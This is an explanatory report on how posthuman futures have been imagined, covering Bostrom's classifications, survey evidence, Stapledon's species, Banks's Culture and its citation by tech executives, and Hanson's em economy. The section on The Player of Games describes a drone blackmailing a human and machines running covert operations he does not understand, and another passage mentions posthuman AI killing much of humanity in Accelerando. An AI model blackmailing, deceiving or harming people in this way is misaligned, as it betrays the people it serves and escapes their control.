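# Imagining posthuman futures: how rich the shared stock of scenarios is, what gaps in it cost, and how it could be built up

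## What posthuman futures are, and the claim that too few have been imagined

A posthuman future is one in which beings descended from humans, or made by them, have capacities far beyond those of anyone alive today. These beings might be people whose bodies no longer age, minds running on computers, or machines that people built. Philosophers, novelists, futurists and AI researchers have all tried to describe such futures. Some of them think almost nobody has pictured the posthuman stage in serious detail, while others reply that novelists have been doing so for a century.

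### What counts as posthuman

In the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), a being is posthuman if it has at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Somebody who stayed fit to the age of 300 would therefore be posthuman, even if they were ordinary in every other way.

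The definition leaves open whether a posthuman life is good. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now living could benefit from some way of becoming posthuman, but he grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched. As an example, he describes a person celebrating a 170th birthday, who speaks a language that grew out of English and uses it to share thoughts with friends that an unaugmented human could not think. Beyond this point, he concedes, our ability to imagine concretely "trails off". That is to be expected if being posthuman consists largely in having thoughts and experiences closed to us. But the limit applies mainly to inner life. A writer can work out how many such beings there are, what they trade and who governs them without sharing their minds.

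Scholars in the humanities use "posthuman" to mean something else. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, is about a change in how people understand themselves, from the self-contained individual of liberal thought to a self continuous with its machines and its information. In this sense, a person with an unaltered body can already be posthuman. Bostrom sets this aside in a footnote as a completely different concept. Critical posthumanism, the wider school, questions the privileged place that Western thought gives to the human, and its practitioners can work entirely on the present. This report is about posthumanity in Bostrom's sense.

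### Scenarios, visions, worlds and canons

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that doesn't claim the future will happen. A couple planning an outdoor wedding make a scenario when they work out where the guests will stand if it rains, without predicting rain. Defence planners do the same with invasions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, recommends planning this way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. It advises planners to pick futures that are plausible, consequential and require preparation, without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

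A vision is a scenario that somebody presents as desirable, such as an architect's drawing of a park that a council hopes to build. Worldbuilding is the work of making an imagined world coherent. If the organiser of a role-playing game decides that her island kingdom has no iron, she must then decide what its ploughs are made of, who it trades with and why nobody has conquered it.

A scenario canon is a limited set of named scenarios that many people know and use as common reference points. For example, someone arguing about street cameras can mention "Nineteen Eighty-Four" without explaining the plot. Whether a scenario belongs to a canon depends on its audience as much as on its text, so even a carefully built world is not part of one if only its author has read it.

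### Two classifications of the long run

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He widens "posthuman" here from beings to whole societies. A posthuman condition is a level of technological or economic development that radically changes human life, whether or not anybody has altered human biology.

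Extinction, in this scheme, means dying out without a meaningful successor. Recurrent collapse means that civilisation falls and rebuilds over and over. This would require an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down every civilisation but too weak to kill the species, and impossible for any rebuilt society to escape. A plateau means that technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level. Bostrom considers whether physical law, technical difficulty or collective refusal could hold humanity there, and finds each explanation weak. Refusal, for instance, would have to be global and last for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might amount to a posthuman condition.

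The two middle families become less likely the further ahead we look. Suppose that in each century there is a one per cent chance that civilisation leaves the narrow band of roughly human conditions, upward or downward (the figure is invented for illustration). The chance that it is still inside after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 10,000 years and about one in 23,000 after 100,000 years. Bostrom makes this argument without numbers and notes that it fails if the chance of leaving shrinks toward zero fast enough. A very stable political order might make the chance shrink that fast on a plateau. Otherwise, the long-run outcome is extinction or posthumanity.

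Unlike extinction, posthumanity leaves an enormous amount of life to describe, but Bostrom's scheme contains little about it. He separates a gradual ascent into the posthuman condition from an abrupt one, which he calls the singularity hypothesis, and the two differ in speed. His most detailed mechanism is uploading, or brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain finely enough to reconstruct its network of neurons, then running the result on a computer. Since copying software may take only minutes or hours, the population of emulated minds could explode. This explains how a society might become posthuman, but the essay offers little about how the copies would then live beyond their numbers, their long lives and their control over what they sense.

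Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), adds divisions among failures but none among successes. It covers threats that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom separates a civilisation that reaches technological maturity (close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature) with flaws that cannot be fixed from one that reaches it well but is later ruined. He suspects that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, and takes this as a reason to keep options open.

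Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii, sorted the images of the future he found in politics, business and popular culture into a different set of four. In *growth*, the present economy keeps expanding, and in *collapse*, it breaks down. In *discipline*, a society organises itself around limits or a shared set of values, and in *transformation*, new technology or spiritual change ends the present form of human life. Dator used the set in workshops, where each group worked within a different future so that the participants could not all plan for growth.

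Dator's scheme has no separate category for extinction, and Bostrom's has none for growth, since growth that continues long enough takes a society out of the human condition. (Bostrom estimates that at the pace of the half-century before he wrote, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100.) Both schemes put all posthuman futures in a single category. That category would include emulated minds copying themselves by the million, a long-lived species scattered over several planets, and a lone superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that keeps humans in comfort. Similarly, a historian who sorted societies into "died out", "kept failing", "never farmed" and "farmed" would put Sumer and Singapore together. Bostrom's scheme is useful for structuring an argument about the long run, and Dator's for getting a workshop to think more freely, but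 neither offers different posthuman futures to choose from.

### The evidence that little work exists

The best-known figure in support of the complaint is Bostrom's chart of how many papers the Scopus database listed in August 2012 on dung beetles, Star Trek, zinc oxalate and human extinction. He used it to show how little academic attention existential risk receives. The chart has no printed values, but *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, reports 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

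The gap is real, though its size depends on the search. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* repeats the comparison on Google Scholar in February 2019, for work since 2018, and finds 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raises the second figure to 940. A still longer list of terms, with bare citations excluded, returns more results for risk than for dung beetles. But a sample of the results shows that the beetle papers are on topic, while many of the risk papers have nothing to do with the end of humanity. Bostrom acknowledges in his notes that much literature is relevant to individual risks without treating extinction as such. *Extinction of the human species* records that the field has grown. *Democratising Risk* describes it as still relatively small, with institutions that have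 received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists.

None of these counts includes a search for pictures of posthuman life. They cover research on extinction, the future in which there are no posthumans, so a new paper on supervolcanoes narrows the gap with research on beetles without describing any posthuman future. At most, the counts support the inference that if scholars have neglected the survival of the species, they have probably neglected what comes after it too. That inference is plausible but weak, because the people who study one subject need not be the people who study the other. A 2026 overview, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, says directly that the question of what to aim for has had comparatively little attention, but it offers no count.

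A second line of evidence comes from a web survey about the future, completed by 572 people from 24 countries between January and April 2004. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports that respondents' ability to imagine the future goes "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. The word "future" brought to mind a point 15 years off on average, with a median of 10. *Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad, 2007) uses the same data to show how clearly respondents could imagine ten time frames, from up to one year to over 1,000 years, on a scale from 1 (very clearly) to 4 (not at all clearly). The average rating across all ten was 2.82. People could picture the next two to five years clearly, but the image began to fade badly at ten to twenty. Yet the same people wanted humanity to plan actively for most periods out to more than a century. About half would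 rather have been born in the future, and most of those chose a date 50 to 500 years ahead, well beyond what respondents could generally picture.

The sample limits what we can conclude from this. The researchers sent the survey link to their own correspondents and to mailing lists, and asked recipients to pass it on. Three quarters of respondents lived in the United States, and nearly 45 per cent held a postgraduate degree. Tonn and Conrad say that such a sample cannot yield percentages for any population. The Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don’t Think about the Future* (2017) reports that more than half of over 2,800 adults rarely or never think about the "far future". This larger poll points in the same direction, but it measured how often people think about the future, not how well they imagine it.

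Even a perfect sample would not show whether too few futures have been imagined, because respondents rated how clearly they could imagine the future, not how many scenarios they knew. Someone who can't picture the year 2300 as a place where real people will live might still be able to describe the politics of Star Trek at length. Tonn and colleagues themselves conclude that individuals have "diverse and rich conceptions about the future". The survey also can't establish why people imagine distant times less clearly. Perhaps nobody has supplied good scenarios, or perhaps distant times are hard to picture however many scenarios one has read.

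### The reply from fiction, and five measures

People who think the complaint is overstated point to science fiction, which has produced many posthuman species, civilisations and machine minds since Olaf Stapledon's novels of the 1930s. Bostrom would exclude most of these because he considers only futures that are meant to be literally plausible, and he observes that writers more often use the future to project hopes and fears or as a setting for drama and satire. This restriction makes sense for forming true beliefs, but it is less obviously right for surveying possibilities, because a writer can come up with a workable society without believing that it will exist.

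The futurist Richard Slaughter raises a different doubt, about variety. In *Futures beyond dystopia*, Slaughter (1998) argues that most stories and serious accounts of the near future fall into two groups, technological optimism and ruin. He calls this the "binary future" and names the darker group after the film *Terminator 2*. His most telling example is Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which tiny machines can build almost anything out of simple elements. He complains that the technology has changed beyond recognition while the characters' drives are the same as ours. By Bostrom's definition, such a book may contain hardly any posthumans. Slaughter bases his case on a close look at two novels and one work of non-fiction, and he allows that earlier science fiction supplied "a profusion of divergent visions", so his claim is a critic's judgement about a period rather than a survey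 of the genre.

Part of the quarrel comes from treating the stock of imagined futures as a single quantity. Five measures keep its aspects apart:

- *Range* is the number of different kinds of future. Ten novels about a robot revolt may add only one.
- *Depth* is how fully an author has worked a future out, down to its institutions, its economy and an ordinary day.
- *Path* is whether the account explains how the world gets there from here.
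- *Reach* is how many people know it.
- *Use* is whether decisions refer to it.

Bostrom's 170th birthday scenario does modestly on the first three. In a page, it describes one kind of life, with a believable personal path from better knees to new art forms, but it doesn't describe an economy or a government. The *Terminator* future is very widely known but covers a very narrow range of possibilities.

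Range and reach can even conflict. If each reader knows ten posthuman futures picked at random from a library of 1,000, two readers will have at least one in common about one time in ten. If the library holds only 20, they will share five on average and almost certainly at least one. The larger library contains more ideas but gives its readers much less to argue about together. In practice, readers crowd toward a few famous works, which restores the common ground but leaves it only as varied as those works happen to be. A large literature can therefore coexist with a thin shared stock, either because few people know the same futures or because the ones many people know are limited to a famous few.

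## Fiction: Stapledon's future history and Banks's Culture

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) contains more kinds of posthuman than almost any other book, but few people outside science fiction have read it. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks spent 25 years writing about a single posthuman civilisation, the Culture, which is better known. The heads of several large AI companies now mention it by name when they talk about the future.

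### Eighteen human species

*Last and First Men* is closer to a history book than a novel, with hardly any characters or dialogue. Its narrator, a member of the last human species, transmits the history back through time into the mind of a present-day novelist, who believes he is making it up. The history covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which we are the first.

Stapledon's future history begins with European wars that leave the United States and China as the only great powers. The two fight each other, and a World State emerges, which lasts about 4,000 years, until it runs out of fossil fuel. A much later civilisation in Patagonia accidentally sets off an underground explosion that makes most of the planet uninhabitable. Thirty-five people at the North Pole survive, and ten million years later some of their descendants have become the Second Men.

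| Species | Origin | Body and mind | Society and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Evolution | Large heads; adult at 50, in decline from about 190 | Almost no egotism; a war with Martians ruins them just as they are about to design a successor |
| Third | Evolution | Little more than half the Second Men's height, with six very skilful fingers | A religion of music; a passion for redesigning living things |
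| Fourth | Third Men breed them | Giant brains with almost no body | They rule their makers, then wipe most of them out |
| Fifth | Fourth Men design them | More than twice our height | The most advanced technology Earth has seen; they move to Venus and exterminate its natives |
| Sixth | Decline on Venus | Smaller and duller than their ancestors | They repeat our mistakes |
| Seventh | Sixth Men design them | Small and able to fly | They live for the joy of flight |
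| Eighth | Design | Sturdy and strictly ground-dwelling | They design the Ninth Men to settle Neptune |
| Ninth to Thirteenth | Design, then evolution | Dwarfs whose descendants become animals; intelligence later returns in a rabbit-like species | Primitive peoples that rise and die out |
| Fourteenth to Sixteenth | Evolution, then design | Neptunian counterparts of earlier species | The cycle of rise and collapse finally stops |
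| Seventeenth and Eighteenth | Design | Minds that can fuse; the Eighteenth Men do not age | Families of many sub-sexes, a single mind for the whole species, and ritual cannibalism |

Stapledon changes much more than intelligence from one species to the next. The Fourth Men have enormous intellects, but they reach the limit of what they can understand and conclude that they lack the bodies and emotions to go further, so they give both to the Fifth Men. By Bostrom's definition, the Second Men are posthuman because of their long healthy lives, and the Eighteenth because they exceed us in every central capacity. The Sixth Men are also our descendants, but they aren't posthuman.

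The book's future is also hard to place in just one of Bostrom's four families of long-run futures. Stapledon's humans go through recurrent collapse for hundreds of millions of years, but several of the civilisations that collapse are posthuman, and the line ends in extinction when an exploding star destroys the solar system. A species can apparently pass through three of the families in turn, and becoming posthuman doesn't guarantee staying so.

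Some of this came from scientists of Stapledon's time. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a short book about three obstacles to reason: the material world, the body and our own desires. He proposed to deal with the material world by building hollow globes in space, about ten miles wide, where thousands of people would live. People would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary flesh, and then surgeons would move their brains into cylinders and attach mechanical senses and limbs. Brains wired to one another could form a compound mind that outlived all its members. Desire worried him most, because people might not want any of this. He thought humanity might split, with the altered branch leaving for space and the others staying on Earth in a sort of well-run zoo.

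The Fourth Men's brains and the Eighteenth Men's shared mind closely resemble Bernal's proposals. Stapledon thanks Bernal for the idea of artificial planets in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), a later history of the whole universe. The move to Venus resembles the one in *The Last Judgment*, a 1927 essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Bernal describes one great transformation, but Stapledon goes further and keeps asking what the transformed beings would want to turn themselves into next.

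The book's depth is uneven, with six of its sixteen chapters about our own species and only a page or so on some later ones. It does have a path, since each species arises from the one before for a stated reason. Its readers have been few but influential. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke said no other book had influenced his life more, and the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith discovered that he and Clarke had both borrowed it as teenagers from the same country library in Somerset. C. S. Lewis admired the book's invention but hated its philosophy. He thought it satanic for humanity to survive by exterminating the natives of another planet, and he made the chief villain of his own space novels a champion of the idea. Lewis used the scenario in a moral argument, but it's hard to find a practical decision that anybody made with Stapledon's species in mind.

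Later novelists filled in what Stapledon had skipped. His species mostly follow one another, but in Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) several kinds of descendant share the thirtieth century: minds that live as software, minds in robot bodies, and biological people who have altered their genes in so many ways that some specialise in interpreting between the rest. Egan also tries to portray the inner life that Bostrom thought we could hardly imagine. His opening chapter shows, stage by stage, how a software mind without parents grows from a seed program until it becomes aware of itself. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) provides a path that begins almost in the present, following one family from a man in Amsterdam with computers in his glasses to a time when, according to an essay in the magazine Strange Horizons, posthumans have turned almost all the matter in the solar system into a gigantic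 superintelligent brain, killing much of humanity in the process. Stross gives these beings an economy that unaltered people can't understand well enough to take part in.

### How the Culture works

Banks published the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, in 1987 and the last, *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in 2012. The Culture is a civilisation of several humanoid species and many intelligent machines, spread through the galaxy on ships and artificial worlds. The largest machines, the Minds, are to humans roughly what humans are to ants. Each large ship or habitat has at least one Mind, which steers it, runs its factories, keeps its people safe and talks with thousands of them at once.

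The Culture has no money because nothing needs to be rationed. It takes energy from stars and raw material from the space around them, and automated factories make whatever people ask for. Most people live on Orbitals, huge ring-shaped habitats that use far less matter than a planet. In a passage from *Consider Phlebas* quoted in Strange Horizons, Banks describes the Culture as regarding money as "a crude, over-complicated form of rationing". Nobody has to work. People live for 350 to 400 years, can change sex if they want, and have glands that release drugs into the blood on demand.

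The Culture has few laws. In his 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks explains that a murderer would get a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the offender to make sure it doesn't happen again, and would stop being invited to parties. He thought such a society could hold together because ships and habitats in space are self-sufficient and can move away, so a central government would struggle to control them, while the people on board depend on one another for their lives. He expected this to produce "socialism within, anarchy without".

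The freedom to leave is therefore central to the arrangement. A citizen who dislikes one Orbital can move to another or leave the Culture, and whole groups do so. When the Culture votes for war against the Idirans, a religious empire, part of it secedes as the Peace Faction. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a society built on exit needs somebody strong enough to stop others from preventing people from leaving, and nobody can exit from whoever holds that power. In the Culture, the Minds hold it, and the arrangement works because they are nice, which Banks more or less takes as given.

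Two other institutions are important to the plots. Contact is the part of the Culture that explores and deals with other civilisations. Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service, handles its covert and morally dubious work.

The Culture scores very high on depth, since readers know its manners, architecture, sense of humour and foreign policy. It adds only one kind of future, or at most a few if we count neighbouring societies. It scores close to zero on path because the Culture does not descend from us, so the series doesn't show how anyone on Earth would get to a posthuman society like this one. Banks dates the Idiran war to the fourteenth century of our calendar. In his novella *The State of the Art*, a Contact ship visits Earth in 1977, when the Culture is already thousands of years old, and decides to leave us alone.

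### Who cites it, and for what

Elon Musk has persistently championed the Culture. In 2018 he called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described. Carroll recalls the post with some disbelief in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. VICE reports that Musk also named the floating platforms on which SpaceX lands its rockets after Culture ships, including *Of Course I Still Love You*. At a Paris technology fair in 2024 he said that the books were probably the best vision of a future with AI, according to the transcript in Language Log's *The future of AI* (2024). Fortune (2025) reports that he pointed to them again as a picture of a world without money.

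The latest instance is a July 2026 interview, The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that robots will then provide more goods and services than anybody could consume. He says that money "won't matter in 2036" and that work will be optional, in the way that growing vegetables is optional for people who live near a shop. The historian Niall Ferguson reports in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026) that Musk openly credited Banks with these ideas about the effects of AI.

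Other executives take different things from the novels. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026), an article by two literary scholars, collects their remarks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future" and values it for showing humans living alongside AI after building it. Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite when Amazon was trying to adapt the books for television, and Mark Zuckerberg put *The Player of Games* on his public reading list in 2015. The abstract also names Sam Altman of OpenAI among Banks's declared admirers, but the article only shows commentators comparing Altman's plans to the Culture.

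Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most detailed use of a single novel, *The Player of Games*, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In the novel, a champion game-player from the Culture visits the Empire of Azad, which chooses its emperor through a game so complex that players' strategies express their political beliefs. The visitor plays as a citizen of the Culture would and beats the emperor. Amodei uses the story to illustrate that cooperative and humane values can win even in a contest designed for ruthless people.

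### What the admirers leave out

The plot of *The Player of Games* is less comforting than this summary. Special Circumstances wants the cruel Azadian empire to fall and needs somebody to win the game. A drone tempts the player, Gurgeh, into cheating in a match at home, then uses a recording of it to blackmail him into going. Nobody tells him the purpose of his trip until the empire is in ruins. Cooperative values win, but through a covert operation that machines planned and a human carried out without understanding it.

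Boucher and McAvan think that Special Circumstances is what attracts the industry, because it lets the reader side with a small group of superior minds who do harm now for the sake of a greater good later. This is an interpretation of the novels more than a finding about executives, and none of the remarks they collect in that survey mentions Special Circumstances with approval. But the novels do contain the moral problem. In an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, Banks puts the death toll of the Idiran war at about 851 billion. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture meddles in another species' politics and sets off a civil war that kills billions.

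The citations also leave out ownership. In *The billionaire who did away with money* (2026), the Marxist economists Bellofiore and Vertova complain that Musk confuses the ability to produce things with the right to have them. The Culture has almost no private property, so nobody can own the machines everyone else depends on. When the interviewer asked Musk whether he would sell his robots or use them himself to make goods, he answered that it would be vain to imagine himself controlling an AI vastly smarter than he is. That may be true of the distant future, but it doesn't settle who owns the robots until then. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that he holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX and defends this as a way to keep the company aimed at Mars.

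Power is the remaining omission, though Musk is more candid about it than he used to be. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once feared humans would become the AI's pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy creatures. According to Bellofiore and Vertova, she told him that the Culture didn't appeal to her because its humans have so little agency compared with the Minds. Banks's characters worry about this too. Many of his heroes are Culture citizens bored by safety or outsiders who distrust machines, and the main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he distrusts machines.

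It is hard to establish whether the novels have changed any decision. Boucher and McAvan describe the Culture as a ready-made vocabulary for justifying plans and giving them a vision, but they don't claim that executives are trying to turn fiction into fact. That fits the public record fairly well. The novels' influence on the names of landing platforms is real but trivial. The best candidate for a more substantial influence is Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. An opinion piece in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'*, connects Musk's case for brain implants to the "neural lace" in Banks's novels, a mesh that grows through the brain. But Musk could have wanted brain implants without reading Banks.

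### Hopes and fears across 300 works

Stapledon and Banks are two writers, and neither is typical. For the wider picture, the best-known study is *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and sorted the recurring themes into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear:

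- We might live much longer, or lose our identity and humanity in the process.
- We might be free of work, or find ourselves obsolete.
- Machines might satisfy our desires, or they might satisfy them so well that people no longer need one another.
- Machines might give us power over others, or turn on us.

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. A robot soldier gives people power while it obeys and begins an uprising when it stops. The Culture breaks this pattern. Its people have no control over the Minds, yet they fully realize the hopes for long life, leisure and pleasure that usually depend on such control. This may be why readers disagree about whether Banks wrote a utopia.

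The scheme lists themes but doesn't measure how often each one occurs. It also covers only stories about intelligent machines, so it would exclude a novel about long-lived humans without AI. Even so, it suggests that the stories' range is limited. All eight themes are about what machines do for people or to them. Only the pair about long life comes close to exploring what it would be like to be posthuman, and none covers how a society of machines would run its own affairs.

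Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, later surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the eight themes and reported the results in *Scary Robots* (2019). Only two themes, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. Both are among the main attractions of the Culture.

A newer study, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), sorts fictional AIs statistically. Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues worked with science fiction critics and writers to select 115 AI systems, then scored each on nine characteristics. Clustering, a method that groups similar items automatically, produced four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The team placed them on a map with two axes, intelligence and humanity. A Mind fits awkwardly into several of these types, since it is both a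 character with a sense of humour and the structure everyone lives in. Because the 115 systems were chosen partly for their diversity, the results are better evidence of how much fictional AIs can differ than of what an ordinary reader comes across.

### Conflict, dull utopias and fictional evidence

The historian and novelist Ada Palmer thinks that storytelling itself skews the stock of scenarios. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview with two science fiction writers, she argues that fiction contains so many empires because they are easy to write about. A few characters hold the power, so whatever they do matters. A republic with dozens of interlocking offices is much harder to write about, and she points to the difficulty of writing fiction about the European Union. The interviewer, Beatrice Erkers, adds that our imaginations also keep defaulting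 to catastrophe.

Banks's novels support Palmer's view. He invented a society without rulers, but set most of his plots at its edges, among spies, mercenaries and tyrants. Banks explains in much more detail how Azad picks an emperor than how neighbours on an Orbital settle a dispute. Ferguson finds the contrast between the enlightened Culture and its monstrous enemies cartoonish, a flaw to expect when an author has to bring in conflict from outside the society he invented. Stapledon avoided the problem of characters by writing a history, but he still relied on catastrophe, because each species has to make way for the next.

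The need for conflict makes some futures rare in fiction and leaves the quiet parts of others vague, but writers can still portray them. Palmer's own *Terra Ignota* novels, for example, take place in a twenty-fifth century where people choose among several worldwide nations that have no territory, which makes for complicated politics.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, observes in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, because nobody has serious problems; homogeneous, because everybody seems to live the same way; and alien, because so much of what readers know and love is gone. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that past utopias often look dystopian in retrospect.

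The Culture is probably the best counterexample we have. Banks keeps it from being dull by sending its citizens abroad, and from being homogeneous by letting them change their bodies and leave. It has devoted fans, and yet the editor of *The Economist* looked at it and saw a place where humans don't decide anything. Stapledon's Eighteenth Men, with their ritual cannibalism, show how quickly an author's idea of perfection can become alien. If Karnofsky is right, a reader's dislike of a described future is weak evidence that it would be bad to live in. People may find a strange life unattractive on the page and still value it from the inside, just as a medieval farmer might have shuddered at a description of an open-plan office and then rather liked the dentistry. (Or the reader may have noticed a real defect, and the objection gives us no way to tell.)

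Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, makes a more basic complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were past cases to learn from. Screenwriters choose events to make a good film, so a machine rebellion on screen has no bearing on whether real machines will rebel. Few people believe such films literally, but Yudkowsky worries that they take them as a starting point and don't move far enough away.

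Musk, for example, tells people to read the Culture books for a better sense of what the future will be like, in a post on X that Diário de Notícias reproduces. Ferguson lists four assumptions that the novels need: AI leads to limitless abundance, its priorities fit those of many humanoid species, travel between galaxies is possible, and the universe is full of civilisations. He thinks that even the first two are very unlikely. If each assumption had a generous 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen. Every detail Banks adds makes the Culture easier to picture but less likely to come true, and experiments on imagined events suggest that people often feel added detail makes an event more likely.

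Like Bostrom's demand for literal plausibility, the complaint matters for forecasts, but fiction can still supply possibilities, such as abundance without owners or kindness without human control. The complaint becomes more serious when everybody knows the same book. Readers are less likely to mistake the Culture for the default future if they have also read *Diaspora*, in which posthuman software minds have no Minds above them, and *Accelerando*, in which an intelligence explosion takes apart planets while people still live on them.

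## Scholarly books: The Age of Em and Deep Utopia

Two scholars have each written a long book of argument about posthuman life. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist also trained in physics, works out how a society of emulated minds would earn a living, build cities and choose rulers. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that machines have solved every practical problem and asks what people would then live for. Both books depend on the assumption that humans can reason about posthuman societies, which some writers think is impossible.

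### Hanson's method

Hanson begins by assuming that cheap brain emulations, which he calls "ems", exist. An em starts out with the memories, skills and temperament of a particular person. Hanson also assumes that scientists still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks to an em, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. These restrictions matter because they fill the new world with recognisably human minds, which social scientists already know a lot about.

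He then changes as little else as he can. When he needs a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He then goes through areas of life from plumbing to swearing, uses standard results in physics, economics and social science to work out what each would be like, and fits the answers into one consistent picture.

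In Hanson's account of em cities, physics shapes economics. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. If a human takes a tenth of a second to react, this em takes a ten-thousandth, and in that time light travels 30 kilometres. For two such ems to talk in virtual reality without a noticeable lag, a signal must go there and back in that time, so they must be within 15 kilometres of each other, the figure Hanson gives. Ems who work together will therefore crowd into cities. But they can meet without travelling, so traffic no longer limits the size of a city. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short paper on the same scenario, Hanson reports that doubling a present-day city's population raises productivity by about 10 per cent per person and congestion costs by 34 per cent. Because ems avoid most of the congestion, he expects most of them to live in a handful of enormous cities,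 where cooling pipes take up about half the space.

### From copied workers to an economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson's central argument starts from copying. An em is a computer file, so an employer who wants a million accountants can train one and copy it. The supply of workers then grows as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson described the resulting wage to Gizmodo, and in symbols it comes to

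*w = h + T/N + c*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *N* is the number of trained copies, and *c* is whatever extra it takes to get two suitable ems to compete for that kind of work. If training costs $100,000 and a million copies share the bill, training adds ten cents per copy (the figures are invented). So the wage falls towards *h*. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs, with about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost.

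Humans can't live on that, since they need food and houses. Hanson expects them to lose their jobs and retire on their investments in the em economy. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but their total wealth grows quickly. That growth does little for people who own nothing, and he advises readers to build up sources of income other than wages before the em era begins.

Cheap copying also speeds up growth. In a common textbook model, output is proportional to *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 23 per cent, because there is nobody to run the extra machines, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Today we can add machines quickly but not skilled workers, so returns diminish and we have to wait for better technology. An em economy can manufacture both, so it can keep doubling about as fast as its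 factories can reproduce themselves, until land and raw materials run short. Hanson puts the doubling time at a few weeks.

He finds the same answer in history. Each past era had much faster growth and much larger communities than the one before.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Typical community |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | 20 to 50 people |
| Farming | About 1,000 years | 500 to 2,000 people |
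| Industry | About 15 years | 100,000 to 10 million people |
| Ems (projected) | A month or less | Roughly a trillion ems |

The switch to farming made growth 250 times faster, and the switch to industry about 67 times faster. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. That fits the estimate from factories, though two jumps are weak evidence of a trend.

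All copies of the same original person form a "clan". According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson envisions around 1,000 originals, with possibly billions or even trillions of copies of each. A thousand clans of a billion would make a trillion ems. If their economy doubled every month, it would grow nearly 17-million-fold in two years. Hanson expects another era to have replaced theirs by about then. For ems running at 1,000 times our speed, their era would last one or two thousand subjective years. No em would work that long, because minds grow inflexible with experience and ems have to retire within a few subjective centuries.

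Most ems are "spurs", copies that split off at the start of a working day, often work on a task for what feels to them like an hour, and then end or retire. Hanson thinks they'll see ending less as death than as something they have chosen not to remember. Because employers copy the most productive people, ems tend to be clever, hard-working, married and religious, and they might work 12 hours a day. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings and needn't suffer hunger or pain.

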